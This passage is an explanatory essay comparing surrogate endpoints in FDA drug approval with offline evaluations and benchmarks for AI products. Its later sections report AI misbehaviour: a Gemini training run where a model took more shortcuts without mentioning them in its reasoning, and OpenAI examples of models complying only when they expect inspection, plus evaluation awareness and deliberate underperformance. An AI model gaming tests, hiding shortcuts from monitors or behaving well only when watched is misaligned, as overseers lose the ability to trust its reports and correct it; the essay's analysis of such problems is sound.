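N is the number of people with the disease, α is the chance that a useless drug passes, and β is the chance that a good drug fails. The halves mean that the drug is equally likely to work or not. The harm from a useless drug, c₁, is 0.07 per patient, based on American data on the adverse effects of medical treatment. The harm from missing a good drug, c₂, depends on the severity of the disease:

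c₂ = (deaths + years lived with disability) ÷ (deaths + people living with the disease)

Years with disability count for less than full years, according to how serious the disability is. Severity is 0.71 for pancreatic cancer and 0.05 for prostate cancer. For a trial of a given size, the best threshold is then:

threshold = d ÷ 2 − ln(c₂ ÷ c₁) ÷ d

Here d is the effect investigators would expect from a good drug, measured in standard errors. In the best trial for pancreatic cancer, d is about 2.8, so the threshold is 1.4 − 0.8, or about 0.6 standard errors, compared with the usual 1.96. A useless drug would pass this lower threshold about 28% of the time. For prostate cancer, the best threshold is stricter than the usual one, and a useless drug would pass 1.2% of the time. The 2019 version gives these pass rates as ranges, 23.9–27.8% for pancreatic cancer and 1.2–1.5% for prostate cancer.

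These numbers depend heavily on the assumptions. If a pancreatic cancer drug has a 60% chance of working instead of 50%, the best limit rises from 28% to 51%, so the FDA would approve more than half of the useless drugs. The severity score for prostate cancer is also an average that includes many men whose cancer will never harm them, but a man dying of it has as much reason to take risks as any other dying patient.

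A looser standard could also attract bad drugs. A company that knows its drug is useless can still profit from a trial if:

chance of a false positive × profit from approval > cost of the trial

If an ineffective drug has a 2.5% chance of passing a $50 million trial, gambling on the trial is profitable on average when approval is worth more than $2 billion. *Sharp Results for Hypothesis Testing with Risk-Sensitive Agents* (2024) therefore suggests that the FDA might loosen the standard for less lucrative drugs. An earlier analysis, *Incentive-Theoretic Bayesian Inference for Collaborative Science* (2023), assumes that the company keeps its full reward even if the drug is ineffective. Prompt withdrawal would reduce that reward and discourage the gamble, but the small trials typical of accelerated approval encourage it because they cost less.

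The FDA has not adopted such standards. In January 2026 it issued draft guidance on Bayesian methods, which let investigators combine a trial's results with earlier evidence. According to *FDA guidance on Bayesian clinical trials* (2026), a post on a statistics blog, the first approach in the draft still sets the threshold by the usual false-positive rate.

In practice, accelerated approval loosens the standard differently. There may be very little risk that the drug's effect on the surrogate is due to chance, but the FDA accepts a much larger risk that the effect will not help patients. No statistical threshold for the surrogate can reduce that second risk. For a rapidly fatal disease, it might be better to measure survival, the outcome patients care about, and accept weaker statistical evidence. By the standard formula, investigators need about 380 deaths to detect a hazard ratio of 0.75,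 but they would need only about 110 if they allowed a useless drug a 25% chance of passing. Patients would still face considerable uncertainty about whether the drug extends life.

### Quality of life, money and lost knowledge

Life years are an incomplete measure of benefit, because a drug may relieve pain without prolonging life or make patients feel worse while extending it. Naci and colleagues cite research finding that fewer than 5% of the cancer drugs approved from 2000 to 2020 improved quality of life, so counting quality of life might not change their results much.

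Tibau and colleagues give a more favourable picture, using a European scale that combines survival and other treatment outcomes with side effects and quality of life. Of the 98 confirmatory trials they could score, 46 showed a high benefit, 29 an intermediate benefit and 23 a low one. But surrogates such as progression-free survival can count towards a trial's score, and these figures cover only drugs that converted to regular approval.

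Patients also disagree about how much uncertainty to accept. Jenny Ahlstrom, who has multiple myeloma and runs a patient organisation, says in *Every Second Counts*, an HMP Global Learning Network article co-written by two Johnson & Johnson employees, that she has benefited from the new drugs. Other patients would rather wait for proof of longer survival, according to research cited by Naci and colleagues. Early approval gives both groups a choice, but only if their doctors explain what nobody yet knows about the drug.

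The spending is harder to justify. American analysts often treat $100,000 to $150,000 per year of healthy life as good value. If Medicare could buy life years elsewhere for $150,000 each, $20.1 billion would pay for 134,000, far more than the 76,164 that patients gained. On that comparison, early access did more harm than good, because other patients went without care that would have done more good.

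Medicare would not necessarily have spent the savings so well, and some of the drugs were bargains. The estimate also assumes that patients in single-group trials would otherwise have had no treatment to pay for, which overstates the extra cost, but it leaves out the cost of giving the drugs and monitoring patients, which understates it. Early approval does not have to lead to such high prices. Cutting the extra spending by 43% would have reduced the average to $150,000 per life year. Naci and colleagues suggest that Medicare pay less for a drug until its maker shows a clinical benefit, which would also encourage companies to finish their trials.

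Early access can also prevent anyone from learning whether a drug works, because it makes randomised trials hard to recruit for. For 11 of the 90 indications in the Medicare study, the effect on survival is unknown because the drug's trials had no control group. The FDA has already converted six of these to regular approval, so the companies no longer have to find out. Future patients will have to decide on these drugs without knowing whether they prolong life. Researchers also lose trials that could have tested the surrogate, so the FDA will have less evidence about it when another company proposes to use it.

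## Can AI systems be judged by proxy measurements on the same terms?

Companies that build products on language models, the AI systems behind chatbots, face a choice much like the FDA's. They can check whether a change improves the product by running an A/B test, a randomised trial in which some users get the new version and others keep the old one. A quicker option is an offline test, in which the new version completes a fixed set of tasks and another language model often marks the answers. If the offline score is a good surrogate for the effect on users, the company can release the change without an A/B test.

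*When Can You Ship on Evals Alone* (Schultzberg, 2026) applies the trial-level method for surrogate endpoints to this decision, treating each change to a product as a trial. Schultzberg, who works at the streaming company Spotify, uses an invented customer-support assistant as his main example. The offline test measures how often the assistant's replies would correctly resolve a customer's problem. The outcome is how often customers get their problem resolved without needing a human agent or coming back within seven days. The question is whether changes that improve the test score also resolve more problems.

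### What the test has to predict

Developers usually defend an offline test with other evidence. They may show that the AI judge agrees with human judges, or that a benchmark, a standard set of test tasks, ranks models in the same order as people do. Schultzberg distinguishes four levels of validity:

| Level | What researchers compare |
|---|---|
| Output | The AI judge's verdict and a person's verdict on the same answer |
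| Cross-system | Different models' benchmark scores and people's preferences among those models |
| Unit | The surrogate and the outcome for each user within one trial |
| Trial | The effects of many changes on the test score and on users |

A release decision depends on the trial-level association, which is how well a system's effect on the proxy predicts its effect on the outcome. An AI judge could agree with people about every reply, and customers might still need a human agent just as often after a higher-scoring system is released.

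Unit-level surrogacy means meeting the Prentice criteria within a trial. Schultzberg proves that it is independent of trial-level surrogacy by constructing an example of each without the other. In the first example, every change raises the test score by 1 or 2 points and affects users only through the score, as Prentice's last criterion requires. But the higher score helps users with half of the changes and harms them with the other half, always by exactly 1 point on the outcome. A change that raises the score by 2 points is therefore as likely to harm users as one that raises it by 1. In the second example, every change improves the score and the outcome by the same amount but through separate routes. The score captures none of the effect within a trial, yet a change's effect on the score perfectly predicts its effect on users.

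Complete response in breast cancer was already an example of a surrogate that can predict how individual patients will do without predicting whether a drug will help. The proof shows that even a surrogate that passes Prentice's much stricter test in every past trial may be useless for judging the next treatment.

Even with good trial-level surrogacy, a company may still need to run most of its trials. Suppose the true trial-level R² for the support assistant is 0.6, and the company accepts a 10% risk that a change it releases does not help users. Under Schultzberg's other assumptions, it can release changes that raise the test score by at least 2.94 percentage points, which is the surrogate threshold effect. It can reject changes that lower the score by at least 3.02 points, with the same 10% risk of rejecting a good one. The company can make only about a fifth of its decisions this way and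 still needs A/B tests for the rest. If the R² were 0.9, it could make about 43% of its decisions from the offline test.

### Noisy estimates and biased judges

The company has to estimate the R² from past changes, and random error in those estimates makes the relationship look weaker than it is. Schultzberg corrects for this with the reliability of each measurement, the share of its variation between changes that is real:

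reliability = variance of true effects ÷ (variance of true effects + variance of random error)

For the support assistant, the reliability is 4 ÷ (4 + 1) = 0.8 for the offline test and 0.09 ÷ (0.09 + 0.09) = 0.5 for the A/B tests. The R² that the company would observe is:

0.8 × 0.5 × 0.6 = 0.24

A company that relied on this figure might abandon a useful test. It can instead roughly estimate the random error from the number of tasks and users, and subtract it. Schultzberg simulated companies with 200 past changes, a true R² of 0.5, and as much random error as real variation. The uncorrected R² averaged about 0.13 and the corrected one about 0.53, although individual corrected estimates were typically off by 0.17.

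The correction can also make a test look too good. Many companies run A/B tests only on changes that already did well offline, so their records cover a narrow range of scores. Subtracting the random error can then remove more variation than the records contain. In one of Schultzberg's examples, a true R² of 0.6 appears as 1. This is a concern for drug research too, because companies rarely run large trials of drugs that did nothing for the surrogate in small ones.

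A biased AI judge is a different problem, because more data does not remove the bias. Suppose the judge passes 90% of good answers and fails 95% of bad ones. If these rates are the same for both versions of the product, the judge shrinks every effect by the same factor, 0.90 + 0.95 − 1 = 0.85. A true improvement of 2 percentage points then appears as 1.7. This does no harm as long as the company uses the same scale throughout.

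But suppose the judge passes only 87% of the new version's good answers, perhaps because it dislikes their style. If 65% of the new version's answers are good, the observed effect becomes:

0.85 × 2.0 − 0.03 × 65 = −0.25 percentage points

The change now appears to make the product worse. Having the judge mark more answers would only make the company more confident in the wrong result. In a cancer trial, investigators can prevent similar bias by hiding the treatment from the doctor who reads the scans. Hiding the version from an AI judge may not work, because the answers can reveal it. Researchers have also found that language models favour their own writing. Schultzberg recommends having people mark a sample of answers from both versions, which would show whether the judge treats them differently.

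### The Upworthy headlines

Schultzberg tried the method on real data from Upworthy, a website that had tested different headlines for the same article on randomly chosen readers. After excluding flawed and very small experiments, he had 183 left, each comparing two headlines. GPT-4o-mini, a small OpenAI model from 2024, rated how clearly each headline told readers what they would get, on a scale from 0 to 100. This rating was the surrogate, and the outcome was how many readers clicked.

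The corrected R² was 0.023. Releasing a headline with at most a 10% risk of gaining no clicks would have required the rating to rise by 134 points, which is impossible on a 100-point scale. The method therefore sent every headline to an A/B test, as it should when a surrogate is useless.

Random error does not explain the result, because both measurements were fairly reliable (0.93 for the ratings and 0.74 for the clicks). More likely, clear headlines are not especially tempting. Schultzberg chose a rating that measured something different from clicks, so the result is no evidence against offline tests in general, and it concerns headlines rather than changes to an AI product. But it does show that researchers can precisely measure a surrogate based on a sensible definition of quality without learning anything about the outcome they care about.

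### When the outcome data disappear

Once a company releases the changes with the highest offline scores without testing them, it runs A/B tests only on changes with middling scores, so it no longer learns how users respond to the highest-scoring ones. Those changes could stop helping users while the results of the remaining A/B tests look the same as before, and Schultzberg proves that no analysis of the remaining data can rule this out.

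He simulated a company whose developers start producing changes that do well on the test without helping users. The company had accepted a 10% risk for each release, but 31% of the changes it released either didn't help users or harmed them, about six from each round of 150 candidates. Statistical monitoring of the remaining A/B tests detected the problem in only 1.7% of simulations. When the company also ran A/B tests on a random 40% of the changes due for release, it detected the problem in 96% of simulations, typically after three or four rounds.

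Drug approval can lose outcome data in the same way. Once the FDA accepts a surrogate for regular approval, companies have little reason to measure survival. After accelerated approval, survival data are often missing too, because confirmatory trials run late or rely on a surrogate. Researchers would not have noticed that progression-free survival had weakened as a surrogate in colorectal cancer if later trials had stopped recording deaths.

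The FDA could borrow the idea of random audits by requiring outcome trials for a randomly chosen share of the drugs it approves on accepted surrogates. The choice would have to be random, because companies would otherwise volunteer the drugs they expected to do well. The trials would be expensive, but they would test the surrogate as well as the drug, so the results would inform every later approval based on the same surrogate.

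### Health benchmarks and real patients

AI developers often cite high benchmark scores as early evidence that a model is ready for medical use. Raman, Cortes-Gomez and colleagues (2026), in *Healthcare LLM Benchmarks Are Only as Good as Their Explicit Assumptions*, draw on research on surrogate endpoints to argue that a benchmark cannot establish this by itself. They reanalysed a randomised trial in which members of the public used language models as medical assistants. The models identified the condition 95% of the time when given complete case descriptions written by doctors. People who consulted the models in conversation identified it 34% of the time, no better than people without a model.

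Raman and colleagues divided this loss into steps. Replacing the doctors' descriptions with patients' own questions lowered accuracy from 95% to 83%. Letting the conversation continue over several messages lowered it to 64%. They attribute the remaining 30 points, from 64% to 34%, to what people did with the advice. A better benchmark could include patients' questions and longer conversations, which account for 31 points of the loss. But no benchmark can measure whether people follow good advice, so developers also need to study real users.

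These figures come from one trial, and Raman and colleagues present them as an illustration. The benchmark could still be a good surrogate despite the gap between 95% and 34%. If a model that scored 5 points higher on the benchmark also did 5 points better with real users, a company could use the benchmark to choose between models, as long as it did not quote the score as the accuracy patients would get. Checking this would require comparing many models or versions on both measures, as Schultzberg proposes.

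In another study that Raman and colleagues discuss, health workers' opinions look more like a failed surrogate. The workers rated notes more favourably when a language model had helped to write them, but the model did not help them give tests for conditions such as malaria to the patients who needed them. Anyone who relied on the workers' opinions would have concluded that the model improved care.

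Raman and colleagues make an exception for coding, where a developer can run a program and see whether it works. There, the test is close to being the outcome. But a program can pass its tests without doing what the developer wanted, and language models sometimes write such programs.

### Google's penalty on written reasoning

Many language models write out their reasoning before they answer, and developers read it for signs of shortcuts, such as exploiting a flaw in the test instead of solving the problem. *Developing Gemini 4 Argon responsibly and safely* (Dragan and Popa, 2026) describes a training run in which Google accidentally applied a penalty for shortcuts to the written reasoning. The case closely resembles a drug that improves a surrogate without treating the disease, though Google described it to explain why it avoids such penalties, not to comment on surrogate endpoints.

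Words associated with shortcuts appeared 61% less often in the model's reasoning, according to Google's *Gemini 4 Argon Safety & Security Report* (2026), as quoted by Cheng (2026) in *Vincent Cheng's Shortform*. Anyone who judged the training by this measurement would have thought it a success. But the share of shortcuts that the model took without mentioning them rose from 11.2% to 36.4%. According to the same report, signs of shortcuts in the model's solutions became 26% more common over that period. If those signs accurately track the number of shortcuts, unmentioned shortcuts roughly quadrupled (1.26 × 36.4 ÷ 11.2 ≈ 4.1).

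The penalty was probably the cause, because mentions of shortcuts stayed roughly constant in a comparable run where the grader could not see the reasoning. But there were only two runs, and the one with the penalty was small and did not contribute to any released model, so the size of the effect could be quite different elsewhere.

Before the penalty, the written reasoning was a fairly good surrogate, since it included almost nine in ten of the model's shortcuts. Training against it made it a worse surrogate. Fluoride similarly raised bone density without making bones stronger, but bone density remained as good a guide for other drugs. A model trained in this way, however, is harder to monitor from then on.

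### AI predictions as surrogates in drug trials

AI can also supply the surrogate in a medical study. *Artificial intelligence surrogates for treatment effect estimation with before-and-after data* (Dean, Neufeld and colleagues, 2026) considers a model that predicts heart failure from an electrocardiogram (ECG), a recording of the heart's electrical activity. Researchers train the model on untreated patients, then give it treated patients' ECGs from before and after treatment. They use the change in predicted risk to estimate the treatment's effect, years before they could count cases of heart failure.

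A model that predicts an outcome accurately from an ECG can still misjudge a treatment's effect, because it misses any change to the heart that the ECG doesn't show. Dean and colleagues demonstrated this with simulated patients whose outcome depended on two hidden variables, only one of which the treatment changed. They compared two models that predicted the outcome equally well, with an R² of about 0.51. The model with precise data on the variable that the treatment changed estimated the effect almost exactly, while the model with precise data on the other variable missed most of it.

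They then studied breast cancer patients who had taken anthracyclines or trastuzumab, both known to raise the risk of heart failure. Given one patient who later developed heart failure and one who did not, their model gave the first a higher risk about 85% of the time. But it estimated the harm from anthracyclines better than the harm from trastuzumab. Anthracyclines cause lasting structural damage to the heart, while trastuzumab blocks a signalling pathway and its effects are thought to be reversible. Dean and colleagues suggest that the ECG model captures structural damage better than the effects of blocking the pathway.

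That explanation is plausible, but the researchers offered it after seeing the results, and only 195 of the patients had taken trastuzumab. When they corrected the model's estimates with real outcomes from half of the patients, the results for both drugs agreed with a conventional analysis. That analysis was not randomised, so it may have its own errors. Still, the correction could save researchers from following every patient for years, and it does not require the surrogate to be valid.

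Some AI measurements carry less risk. The FDA has accepted an AI tool for scoring liver biopsies in trials. If such a tool reads biopsies as accurately as a pathologist, its scores are neither better nor worse surrogates for patient outcomes than the pathologist's.

### Which cases are alike?

A validated surrogate predicts an outcome without explaining it, but only for treatments, or changes to an AI system, that resemble those in the trials used to validate it. Schultzberg calls this resemblance the strongest assumption in his method.

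Combining unlike cases can produce a correlation that is absent within each group. Suppose one group of changes improves both the test score and the outcome by a lot on average, and another group worsens both, but the score does not predict the outcome within either group. A company that combines the groups may find an R² of 0.81. Benchmark comparisons between very different AI models are open to this mistake because a much stronger model does better at nearly everything. The benchmark can rank such models correctly and still be useless for judging a small change to one of them.

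A company can divide its changes into types and check each type separately, but it may not know which differences matter. In another of Schultzberg's simulations, a fifth of the changes had a weaker link between score and outcome, and nobody could tell which ones. The simulated company estimated the overall R² almost correctly, at 0.34, but 26% of the changes it released did not help users, more than the 10% risk it had accepted.

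Knowing how a treatment works can help researchers decide whether a new case resembles earlier ones, as when they set fluoride apart from other osteoporosis drugs. Developers could likewise distrust a model's written reasoning as a measurement once the model has been trained against it. But a plausible mechanism is a poor substitute for outcome data, as the antiarrhythmic drugs in CAST showed. It seems safer to use knowledge of mechanisms to decide when to recheck a surrogate than to exempt a new case from checking.

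### Rare catastrophes and recognisable tests

Trial-level validation requires past trials in which the outcome varied. No such set of trials exists for the worst things an AI system might do, such as helping someone kill thousands of people. If no change to any past system caused a disaster, the effects on the outcome have zero variance, and the formula for R² divides zero by zero. Researchers can count near misses or smaller incidents instead, but those are also surrogates, and nobody can check them against the disaster.

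A long safe record is weaker evidence of safety than it seems. If a system has caused no disaster in a million uses, the true rate could still be about three in a million, and that estimate assumes future uses resemble past ones. Drug regulators also miss rare harms before approval, but those harms usually affect one patient at a time, so regulators can count the cases and act.

AI systems may also behave differently when a task looks like a test, whereas a bone does not become denser because someone is measuring it. Examples of written reasoning published by OpenAI suggest how this could happen. One model, instructed not to use code for its calculations, wrote that it could use code anyway, but that anyone inspecting the conversation would see it, so it had better comply. A model that complies for this reason may not comply when it expects no inspection. In another example, a model given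 an impossible coding task wrote about hidden tests that might run after it submitted its answer.

Comparing test scores with behaviour in real use would reveal this problem in past models. But if a newer model is better at recognising tests, the past relationship between scores and behaviour no longer applies to it, and its test results may look better for that reason alone. Google included evaluation awareness and deliberate underperformance in its safety assessment of Gemini 4 Argon.

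### Cheap trials for software

For ordinary changes, though, software companies can check their surrogates much more easily than drug regulators can. The full Upworthy archive contains 32,487 randomised experiments from a single website, whereas the SABRE group spent years collecting 52 osteoporosis trials. A company can release a change to most users and keep a small random share on the old version, so checking the surrogate does not delay the release. If the change proves harmful, the company can reverse it without a hearing or a search for another treatment. It therefore has much less excuse than the FDA for relying on an unchecked surrogate.

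Inexpensive experiments help only if they measure the right outcome. Clicks, revenue and a week without complaints are easy to record, but they are themselves surrogates for whether the product benefited people. An audit also detects harm only after some users have experienced it, which is acceptable for a bad headline but not for a catastrophe.
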